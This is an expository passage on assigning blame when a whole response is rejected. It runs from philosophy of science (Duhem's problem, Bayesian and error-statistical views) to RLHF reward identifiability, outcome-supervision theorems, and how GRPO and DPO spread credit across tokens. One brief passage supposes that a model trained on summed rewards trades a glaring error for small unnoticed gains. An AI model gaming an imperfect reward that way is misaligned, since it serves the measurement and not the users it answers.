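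Strevens wants to isolate the effect of the refutation itself, and he uses an imaginary scientist called Newstein to show that the same evidence can affect $h$ in other ways. Newstein is brilliant but controversial and has asserted both that $h$ is true and that a certain result will occur. That result would contradict the combination of $h$ and $a$. When it occurs, it counts against $h$, because $h$ and $a$ can't both be true. But it also counts in favor of $h$, because Newstein was right about the result and may well be right about $h$. Only the first effect is relevant to Duhem's problem, and Strevens's formula isolates it by using only the priors and the fact that $h$ and $a$ are not both true.

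According to the formula, a refutation always makes $h$ less probable, unless $h$ was already certain, but the evidence as a whole can still make $h$ more probable. Dorling cites the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The measured effect was wrong by a factor of two, and physicists couldn't find the cause. They still took the experiment as strong support for the theory, because without the currents there was no reason to expect anything like that effect. A thumbs-down can also carry extra information, such as its timing. If it arrives two seconds after the summary appears, the user has probably not read as far as the date, so the opening compliment becomes a more likely cause.

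Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the idealization behind Strevens's formula is much stronger than it looks. Strevens replied that they had misdescribed his assumptions. Some of the disagreement is about what the formula is for. It needs no further assumption about the evidence if it describes only one component of the change, but to give the whole change for both suspects, it needs the evidence to be equally probable in all three remaining cases. That condition is demanding, and it fails badly in the moon example, where the result was fifty times less probable in one of the three cases than in the others.

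For a thumbs-down, how much the posteriors shift depends on how the condition fails. Suppose each flaw has an even chance of provoking a rejection, so that users reject half of the summaries with one flaw and three quarters with two. The posteriors are then 0.75 for the date and 0.125 for the tone, close to the original 0.78 and 0.13. They shift much more when users overlook one kind of flaw and not the other, as in the one-in-fifty example. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two solutions, favors Dorling's.

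### Testing each suspect separately

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, rejects both versions because she thinks degrees of belief are the wrong tool. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), she calls Dorling's exercise a "homework problem", because a Bayesian can look for priors that justify whatever verdict scientists reached. Scientists with the opposite priors and likelihoods would have reached the opposite verdict, and the calculation doesn't show which verdict was right. She also finds the prior of 0.9 for Newton hard to justify, because it leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those nobody has thought of yet.

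Mayo instead proposes testing each auxiliary hypothesis separately. A claim passes a *severe* test if it would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other possible cause of the symptoms or assigning each a probability.

Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that starlight passing near the sun bends about twice as much as Newton's law implied. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes. One suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. Oliver Lodge proposed an effect of the ether, a medium through which he hoped to communicate with his dead son. On Dorling's approach, Lodge's strong faith in Newton would have entitled him to be nearly certain that something other than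 gravity caused the extra bending. In practice, nobody treated his faith as evidence. Critics calculated that the shadow effect would have needed a large drop in temperature, which observers had not recorded. The alternatives failed one by one over about three years.

The same standards could also show that a theory was not at fault. One set of photographs from the eclipse matched Newton's prediction, and Arthur Eddington argued that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Scientists on both sides accepted this because the photographs showed a change of focus, which made them useless for measuring such small shifts. Working within Karl Popper's philosophy, *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) also argues that scientists can measure how well each auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to testing.

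For the bus summary, Mayo's method would mean checking the date against the report and showing other users the same summary without the compliment. These checks would give better grounds for blame than any calculation from the click. But they require new evidence, and a developer with millions of clicks can't gather it for each one, so the developer still needs a rule for dividing the blame.

Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends the Bayesian approach in general but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos, whose view of science it was meant to support. To handle tests with several auxiliary hypotheses or partly reliable sources, he points to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which claims depend on which others. In such a network, one misreading of the report could be a common cause of a wrong date and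 a wrong cost, so the two errors would not have to be treated as independent.

### Comparing likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober also distrusts priors, at least when they are only personal opinions, since one person's opinion gives nobody else a reason to divide the blame in the same way. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, works instead with *likelihoods*, the probabilities that competing hypotheses give to the evidence. In his example, a man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, and we don't know which of two test kits the clinic used. The chances of a positive result are:

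| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Newman doesn't have tuberculosis | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Whichever kit was used, the result is far more probable if Newman is ill, by a factor of about 500 for the Madison kit and 200 for the Middleton. The result is only weak evidence about which kit was used, favoring Madison very slightly if he is ill and Middleton by a factor of 2.5 if he isn't. So the same evidence can bear strongly on a hypothesis and weakly on an auxiliary assumption, even without any priors. Sober takes this to refute the claim that evidence can never bear differently on the two.

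He accepts that in some cases it can't distinguish between them. If you seem to see a printed page, there may be a page in front of you, or an evil demon may have disguised a salami as one. The experience is equally probable either way.

The two-part summary is similar to the salami example. A rejection has probability 0 if both parts are sound and 1 in the other three cases, so the likelihoods are symmetric between the date and the tone. The difference between 0.78 and 0.13 comes entirely from the priors. The likelihoods do differ for the users who rarely notice a wrong date. For them, a flawed tone makes a rejection more probable whether the date is right or wrong.

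Mayo's and Sober's complaints about priors are weaker for summaries than for theories of gravity, because a developer can check a thousand summaries against their reports and count the wrong dates, whereas nobody can count how often theories like Newton's turn out to be true. Sober accepts priors based on such counts, for example when a patient is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease. If the 0.9 and the 0.6 are measured frequencies, then so are 0.78 and 0.13, and they hold for anyone who looks at summaries and users of the same sort. Tone is harder to measure because it depends on what each user finds annoying.

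### How strong beliefs survive

A belief also changes less after a rejection when its prior is strong. Suppose two developers see the same thumbs-down on a warmly worded summary, and both think there is a 60% chance that everything apart from the tone was fine. If both apply the formula correctly, the one who was 99% sure that this user likes a warm tone drops to 97.5%, while the one who was 50% sure drops to 29%.

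In *How to never be wrong* (2018), the psychologist Samuel Gershman uses Strevens's formula to explain why people hold on to beliefs despite evidence against them. He argues that this behavior, which psychologists often attribute to wishful thinking, can be rational if someone has a strong prior for a central belief and can blame something else. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view. That could be reasonable for readers who suspect researchers of bias, because they can treat the unwelcome study as further evidence of that bias.

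He also describes an experiment that changed what people could blame. Participants chose between two mines in search of gold. Some knew that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit would sometimes secretly replace them with rocks. Finding rocks is better evidence of a poor mine when only the tycoon interferes, since he never leaves rocks. Participants learned more from bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit, as the Bayesian account predicts. Overall, they also learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, which may reflect a general optimism.

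Gershman's account also assumes that people expect only a few of the possible excuses to be at all likely, and that each of these excuses predicts the evidence with near certainty. He cites experiments suggesting that people tend to think this way, but he regards it as an open question whether they are rational in this sense, and motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings.

### What a network has in place of priors

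A neural network in training doesn't keep a list of suspects with a probability beside each. The closest thing to a prior in the standard recipe is the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances the two is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

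This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as a prior over responses. That prior gives more weight to responses the model was already likely to write, but it contains no estimate of how often users object to compliments. It also applies only after a reward model has scored the response, when much of the blame has already been divided.

A token's probability is an unreliable guide to whether it caused the rejection. The assistant gave "2021" a probability of only 0.2, which might be a reason to suspect it, but a word can also have a low probability because there were several good ways to continue. "Timetable" may be improbable only because "schedule" would have done just as well. The opening compliment may have been almost certain, even if it contributed to the rejection.

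The way a reward model represents each feature can act like an unintended prior. Suppose a very simple reward model learns one penalty for each of the summary's four features (the compliment, the wrong year, the length and the caveat), with all four penalties starting at zero. One training step on the comparison with the rival summary gives each feature a quarter of the blame, however rare wrong years are. If the model represented length by a number twice as large as the others, the penalty for length would grow twice as fast and also count double in the score, so length would get four sevenths of the blame. Large reward models are far more complicated, but how strongly they represent a feature still need not match how often users object to it.

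The comparison also fails when later evidence arrives. A Bayesian who learns that the date was wrong returns the tone's probability to 0.6, because the rejection had linked the two possible causes. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights and keeps no separate record of that link. If a later example shows that the date was wrong, the model may learn to be more careful with dates, but nothing automatically undoes the blame already assigned to the compliment.

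A large language model may well have learned from text how often people dislike flattery and how rarely they check a date. It could give a sensible list of reasons why a user might have rejected the summary, with rough probabilities, but developers who train on the click alone don't ask it for one.

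## When many rejections are enough to find the fault

A single rejection can't show which part of the bus summary was at fault, but a developer with thousands of verdicts on different summaries can compare them. If people reject summaries with an opening compliment more often than similar summaries without one, the compliment probably contributes to the rejections. Whether such comparisons can identify the faulty part depends on which combinations of parts appear in the data and on how people combine their opinions of the parts into a verdict on the whole.

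### Three responses and one faulty part

Suppose every response consists of two of three parts, A, B and C. Each part adds a fixed amount to the response's score, and the scores contain no noise. AB scores −1, BC scores −1 and AC scores 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the amounts, then:

$$a + b = -1, \qquad b + c = -1, \qquad a + c = 0$$

The first two equations show that $a$ and $c$ are equal. Since they add up to 0, both are 0. That leaves −1 for $b$, so the fault is in B. Two of the responses would not have been enough, because the scores of AB and AC alone would also fit $a = 1$, $b = -2$ and $c = -1$, which puts some of the blame on C.

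The blame here is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine it uniquely. It stops being identifiable if B never appears without a fourth part, D, because the data then determine only the sum of $b$ and $d$. If the sum is −1, B could be the whole problem, or D could, or B could lower the score by 3 points while D raises it by 2. A million more responses of the same sort would not help, but one response with B and without D would. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain, in varied combinations, the parts that later responses will use.

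Blame can stay open even when no two parts always occur together. Suppose each summary opens with either a compliment or a plain sentence and ends with either a caveat or a plain sentence, and the scores are:

| | Caveat at the end | Plain ending |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment at the start | −2 | −1 |
| Plain opening | −1 | 0 |

An even split of the blame takes off one point for the compliment and one for the caveat. An uneven split gives the compliment 0, the plain opening +1, the caveat −2 and the plain ending −1. Both splits reproduce all four scores, because raising both openings by a point and lowering both endings by a point leaves every total unchanged. In both, a plain opening is a point better than a compliment, and a plain ending is a point better than a caveat. The splits differ only in how much each part is worth by itself.

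Whether verdicts are enough to find the fault also depends on how people judge. If users reject a response whenever any part is flawed, as the previous section assumed, one acceptance shows that every part of that response is sound. Accepting AC and rejecting AB is therefore enough to show that B is flawed. If users instead judge a response by the sum of its parts' scores, they can accept one with a bad part because a good part makes up for it.

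### A theorem about learning from totals

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the finished response, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome supervision doesn't need far more data than learning from process supervision. Many researchers had assumed that it does.

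In their setup, a response $\tau$ is a sequence of $H$ steps. At each step the model is in a state $s_h$ (the situation so far) and takes an action $a_h$ (what it does next). An unknown function $r^\star$ gives every combination of state and action a reward, but the developer sees only the total, $R$. The data $\mathcal{D}$ consist of responses with their totals, all produced by one policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose totals come closest to the observed ones:

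$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

This is least squares, the method statisticians use to fit a line through points. For the three responses above, it would give B a reward of −1 and the other parts 0.

The theorem limits the error that results from using $\hat r$ to predict how well some other policy $\pi$ would do. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

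$$\big| J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi) \big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) \, \ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of the policy's responses under the true rewards, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same average under the learned rewards. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of scored responses, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often $\pi$ reaches the state and takes the action to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did.

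Halving the error takes four times as many responses, and keeping the same error with twice as many steps takes eight times as many. Adding candidate reward functions takes relatively little extra data. With $\delta$ at 0.05, going from a million candidates to a billion takes about 40% more.

The bound requires more data when coverage is poor. Suppose the assistant that produced the data opened 99% of its summaries with a compliment, and the developer wants to evaluate a policy that never does. Openings without a compliment are 100 times as common under the new policy, so $C$ is at least 100, and the bound requires at least 100 times as much data as it would for the old policy. If the old assistant always opened with a compliment, $C$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

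Surprisingly, the theorem's $C$ compares the policies one step at a time, while earlier analyses mostly compared how often they produce an entire response. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state is only the step number. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, so $C$ is 2, but it produces its complete sequence of choices about a million times as often.

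The theorem needs three main assumptions. The total reward must be the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function must be among the candidates, and every step the new policy will take must be one that the old policy took reasonably often.

### Good choices without correct blame

The theorem limits the error in a policy's average total reward, but not in the reward for any one step. Jia and colleagues point out that large errors on two steps can cancel when one step gets too much credit and the other too little.

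Their proof shows why this doesn't spoil predictions about new policies. Among responses that pass through the same state halfway, what came before that state has no bearing on what comes after, so the data combine many beginnings with many endings. If the learned rewards were too high for some beginnings and too low for others, no ending could cancel both errors, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals are right, the error must be nearly the same for every beginning that leads to that state, and the endings must have an opposite error that cancels it. The errors therefore also cancel when a new policy recombines familiar steps.

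For example, a policy trained on either split of the blame between a summary's opening and its ending would learn to write both plainly, which produces the best available summary. But if the even split is the true one and the learner found the uneven one, a developer who looked up the scores of the parts would conclude that compliments are harmless and that caveats do twice as much damage as they really do.

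Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to preference pairs by fitting the rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of least squares. The new bound has an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest total reward a response can have. Raising $V$ from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 160 times as large, and offsetting that takes about 27,000 times as many pairs. The factor grows so quickly because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of the gap between two responses. If one response is 6 points better than another, people pick the worse one only about once in 400 comparisons, so telling a gap of 6 from a gap of 7 takes a great many comparisons. Direct preference optimization has a similar guarantee.

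For ordinary language models, though, the guarantee loses most of its value. The model's state at each token is all the text so far, so its last state contains nearly the entire response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing policies step by step then amounts to comparing them on whole responses. If a new policy makes each of a response's 300 tokens 1% more likely than the old one did, it produces that response about 20 times as often. If it makes each token 5% more likely, it produces the response over two million times as often. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this growth, so it also protects coverage.

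The step-by-step advantage remains where different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches one spot by several routes. A developer could try to recover it for text by describing the state more coarsely, for example as "at the end of a summary with no errors so far". But then the rewards for each step may no longer add up to the score. They always do when the state is the full text, because the entire score can be assigned to the last token. If the state leaves out length, the reward for a caveat can't depend on how long the text already is, so the model will be wrong about how a user responds if they mind caveats only in long summaries. The developer therefore has to choose between the full text, which makes the additive assumption trivially true but needs unattainable coverage, and a coarser state, which needs modest coverage but may make the assumption false.

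### What comparisons leave open, however many there are

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would still be unknown with unlimited data. They assume that people compare complete sequences of steps and choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Two things then remain open. The first is the reward for any step that no sequence can reach. The second is a change to the rewards called *potential shaping*, which adds to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ an amount that depends on an arbitrary function $\Phi$:

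$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Each step in a sequence subtracts what the previous step added, so only the value of $\Phi$ at the start remains. If that value is the same for all sequences, every total shifts by the same amount and comparisons between sequences don't change. For example, setting $\Phi$ to 1 after the opening and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, turns the even split of the blame into the uneven one.

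Neither gap matters for choosing the best policy in the same setting, because potential shaping never changes which policies are best and unreachable steps never come up. Both can matter once the setting changes. Suppose a new version of the app lets the assistant leave out the opening. No earlier summary lacked an opening, so the old verdicts contain no information about summaries without one. If the reward model scores a missing opening as 0, leaving it out is as good as writing a plain opening under the even split and a point worse under the uneven one. Skalse and colleagues note that when the new setting differs greatly in which steps can be reached, the learned rewards mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

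Comparing fragments of any length would remove nearly all of the ambiguity, because a fragment can be a single step. People's inconsistency also helps, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they choose the response with the lower total shows how far apart the two totals are. Someone who always chose the response with the higher total would reveal only the order of the responses.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble to show why the sizes of rewards matter. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. Perfectly consistent people prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whatever the size of the win. But the risk is worth taking only if the win is more than 10, and their comparisons can't show whether it is.

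Knox and colleagues describe two more cases in which the best policy can't be identified, even though people judge a sequence by the sum of its rewards. In one, everyone compares sequences of equal length. Adding the same amount to every step then changes no comparison, but it can reverse the best policy. If each step before reaching a goal loses 1 point, the best policy is to go straight there. If each step earns 1 point instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Similarly, comparisons between summaries of equal length can't show whether an extra sentence is a gain or a loss. This problem is less serious for chatbots, because the responses being compared usually differ in length.

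The other case is the usual setup for language models, which treats a whole response as a single step. Comparisons of single steps carry no information about the discount factor, so they can't show, for instance, whether a better answer in the next turn justifies a clarifying question that mildly annoys the user now.

Knox and colleagues propose modeling people's judgments with *regret* instead, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. If people judge this way, unlimited comparisons always identify the best policies. The regret model also predicted human choices better in the researchers' delivery game. However, it assumes that people can recognize the best action, and it offers no advantage for a standard preference pair, because regret and the sum of rewards predict the same choices between two complete responses to the same prompt.

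### When a part could be helping or hurting

These results assume that the learner can see everything that influenced the policy. Zhang constructs a case in which the learner can't, and can't even tell from the data whether a part deserves credit or blame.

Suppose the assistant that writes the bus summary keeps notes about its users that don't appear in the developer's logs. Half of the users plan school transport, and the assistant includes the caveat about school buses for exactly those users. Nobody rejects a summary. Perhaps the planners would have rejected a summary without the caveat, and the other users would have accepted one with it. Including the caveat for everyone, rather than for no one, would then raise acceptance from 50% to 100%. Or perhaps the planners would have accepted a summary without the caveat, and the others would have rejected one with it. Including it for everyone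 would then lower acceptance from 100% to 50%. The logs are the same in both cases, so no method that relies on them can determine which is true.

This failure of coverage is not visible in the logs, which seem to contain summaries with and without the caveat for similar users, even though no planner ever received one without it. Zhang also proves that a developer who can restore the exact situation before the caveat can measure the caveat's effect without bias by collecting verdicts on continuations with and without it.

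Hidden preferences cause this trouble only if they influence both what the assistant writes and what the user thinks of it. If the developer has logged the model's full input, the model's random choice of tokens works like a randomized trial, because the assistant writes "2021" one time in five whether or not the user cares about dates. In practice, few users paste in the same report, so the developer has to pool verdicts from different conversations and assume that a wrong year matters about equally in all of them.

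### How much more data outcomes can take

Under the 2025 theorem, outcome and process supervision are equivalent "up to polynomial factors", so the amounts of data they require may still differ by some power of the number of steps. Several later results concern how large the difference is and what happens when coverage fails.

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studies a learner that has to recognize which chains of reasoning reach the right answer. Process supervision labels each step as correct or incorrect, while outcome supervision labels only the final answer. Guo finds that outcome supervision needs more examples by a factor that grows like $n/\ln n$ for chains of $n$ steps. If the unknown constant factor is 1, it needs about 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The gap exists only if different models can reach the same answers by different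 intermediate steps. Otherwise the step labels add essentially no information beyond the answer's label.

In a test on MATH, a set of competition problems, the chains averaged 14.3 steps. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels, and Guo measured 4.8. The formula is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial factors, because $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. Their theorem is also about choosing a policy, while Guo's result is about recognizing correct chains.

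Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that decides what to try next. If some fixed collection of data could cover every policy reasonably well, outcomes are again almost as good as feedback on each step, and the same is true of preference pairs. Without that condition, learning from outcomes can take exponentially more attempts. They show this with two-step problems in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. With a reward for each step, a known method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, so doubling $d$ multiplies the number of attempts by four. With outcomes only, every method needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in $d$, so doubling $d$ roughly squares that number.

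They also find a weakness in the natural approach of fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration. A mistaken reward model can keep the learner away from the attempts that would correct it, and in the worst case the learner never recovers. Their method avoids this by adjusting the reward model and the plan together.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gets exponential growth from long chains. The question is how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step $t$ out of $H$ was good or bad. Suppose that at most a fraction $\eta$ of the detectable difference survives each later step, because good and bad beginnings often lead to similar situations. To keep the total probability of error down to $\epsilon$, the number of outcomes has to be at least

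$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures the difference right after the step. With $\Delta^2$ at 0.1 and $\eta$ at 0.9, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places from the end. If $\eta$ is 0.7, they reach back only 32 places. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps even in the better case. Emadi explains that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage there gets exponentially worse as the chain gets longer.

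The result fits a long proof for which a program checks only the final answer, but it fits the bus summary poorly. The user judges the whole text, and later sentences don't erase a compliment in the first line. The fraction that survives each step therefore stays close to 1, and distance from the end hardly matters. Users may even notice the opening more than the rest.

### Which assumptions human verdicts meet

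Some of the assumptions are easy to accept. A large neural network can represent many reward functions, so one of them may well be close to the true one, though having so many candidates also increases the amount of data needed. Chen and colleagues also allow verdicts to be random as long as they are right on average, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would qualify if each part of the response raised or lowered the chance of acceptance by a fixed amount.

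That last condition is doubtful. Someone who rejects a summary for any serious error doesn't add up points for its parts. Emadi notes that a sum can then be misleading. In the previous section's example of a response with a hundred parts, 99 are sound on average, yet users reject most such responses. A model trained to raise the sum might make one glaring error in exchange for several small improvements that this user would never notice.

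One set of scores probably can't describe everyone either. Suppose a third of users prefer a short summary to a detailed one and a detailed one to a bulleted one. Another third prefer detailed to bulleted to short, and the rest prefer bulleted to short to detailed. Two thirds of users then prefer short to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to bulleted, and two thirds bulleted to short. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If all three comparisons are equally common, Bradley–Terry training gives the styles equal scores and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair, however many verdicts are collected.

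In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, in general, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to people's actual preferences, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often. If the formula doesn't fit those preferences, showing people different pairs can therefore change the scores even when nobody's opinion has changed.

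They also note that a developer can make the formula fit by drawing each prompt's chosen response from a good source and its rejected response, independently, from a bad one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad source does. This guarantees consistent scores, but they reflect whatever distinguishes the two sources, including any *spurious attribute*, a property that accompanies rejection without being the reason for it.

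The amount of data needed also depends on how clear-cut the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. If people only compared short summaries with short ones and long with long, no number of verdicts would show which length they prefer.

Developers can do more about coverage than about any of the other assumptions. They could have the assistant leave the compliment out of a random half of its summaries, which would lower the coverage ratio for a plain opening from 100 to 2. If users reject 30% of the summaries with a compliment and 25% of those without one, developers need about 1,250 verdicts on each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 30% and 29%, they need about 33,000 on each half.

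## What training does with an unexplained rejection

Policy-gradient methods and direct preference optimization (DPO), two widely used kinds of training algorithm, spread the blame for a rejection differently, but neither first locates the fault in the response.

### The same advantage for every token

In policy-gradient training, which includes the reinforcement learning step of classic RLHF, each reward changes the model's *weights* $\theta$, the billions of numbers that determine which token it writes next:

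$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes token $y_t$ more likely. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better the response did than expected. If $A$ is negative, the update makes every token of the response less likely in its context. $A$ has no subscript $t$ because every token receives the same value, whether it belongs to a correct caveat or a wrong year.

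Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, softens this with a second network that estimates at every token how well the response will turn out. The advantage can then vary along the response. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train such a network to be accurate everywhere, and that the network is typically about as large as the policy itself. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and all the tokens of response $i$ get the advantage

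$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the assistant writes four summaries of the bus report. A reward model predicts that the user will accept three and reject one, so it gives those three a score of 1 and the other a 0. The mean score is 0.75 and the population standard deviation is 0.433.

| Summary | Year | Caveat | Reward | Advantage of every token |
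|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | Yes | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 2022 | No | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 2022 | No | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 2021 | Yes | 0 | −1.73 |

The rejected summary's advantage of −1.73 applies to its correct caveat as much as to its wrong date. Summary 1 also contains the caveat, but the caveat's total advantage across the two summaries is still −1.15, so this group pushes the model towards leaving caveats out. If all four summaries had contained the caveat, its total would have been zero.

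A rejection counts for more when it is rare. If a fraction $p$ of the model's responses to a prompt succeed, each rejected one gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This is −0.58 when three out of four responses fail and −7.9 when one out of 64 fails (64 is the group size in *DeepSeekMath*). If all the responses in a group get the same reward, the group has no effect. The original formula also divides each response's update by its length, so each token in a long rejected summary gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. Many later versions weight all tokens equally.

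Tokens with the same advantage $A$ can still change by different amounts. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it wrote a token that had probability $p$, the update changes that token's score in proportion to $A(1-p)$, ignoring the fact that all the scores depend on shared weights. For "2021", which had a probability of 0.2, the change is −1.39. The score for "2022" rises by 1.21, because the alternatives gain in proportion to their probabilities. The score of a token that the model was 99% sure of falls by only 0.017. The penalty is therefore largest where the model could easily have written something else. In the caveat, it probably falls mostly on the first word. If the opening compliment was almost certain, a rejection barely reduces its probability, even if the compliment was what annoyed the user.

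### Pairs that differ in one place

DPO trains on preference pairs without generating new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the policy that best balances reward against distance from the starting model $\pi_0$, and solve it for the reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt, this gives

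$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

so a response scores well if training has made it more likely than it was. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, and from it the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

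Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

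Every token in a response still gets the same weight, but the subtraction in the brackets can cancel some tokens' contributions. Suppose two summaries are identical except that the chosen one has "2022" and the rejected one "2021". The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens. Up to the word "March", both sums contain the same tokens in the same contexts, so their gradients cancel exactly and the opening compliment isn't penalized. At the year, the update raises the score of "2022", lowers that of "2021" by the same amount and leaves the other scores at that position unchanged, again ignoring shared weights. Developers can make more pairs that differ only at the error by editing passages that people have marked as faulty.

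The gradients from the tokens after the year don't cancel exactly, even though the words are the same, because the model computes the probability of the caveat given "2022" in one summary and given "2021" in the other. The update makes the caveat more likely after the right year and less likely after the wrong one. If the year hardly affects how the model processes the caveat, the two changes nearly cancel. A later phrase such as "two years ago" depends on the year, so more of its gradient would remain.

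Most pairs are much less tidy. The rejected bus summary opens with a compliment and the short one chosen over it doesn't, so they differ from the first word. After that nothing cancels exactly, not even the findings that both report correctly. At the other extreme, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows a pair from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, in which the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." Everything cancels in that pair, so DPO learns nothing from the verdict.

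### Token scores inside a trained model

The DPO score of a response is also a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Each term can serve as a score for one token, although nobody rated single tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tried this in *From r to Q* with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The scores of the altered words stood out, including those for the second error, while the scores of the other words changed little. The score compares the model after training with the model before it, so it reflects more than how unlikely the altered words were. However, they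 showed this on only a few examples, and the paper calls for a larger study.

The same paper proves that DPO can represent any set of token rewards, up to potential shaping, which comparisons can't determine. If training reached its optimum, a token's score would be its own reward plus the change it causes in the reward expected from the rest of the response. The first word of an unwanted compliment would then get nearly all the blame, because the rest of the compliment is almost certain to follow. A low score would mark where the expected reward dropped, which may be before the words the user disliked.

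DPO can learn to score individual tokens differently, but the information has to come from the differences among many preference pairs and from the model's earlier training. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers can use the resulting token scores for further training.

### When the chosen response loses ground

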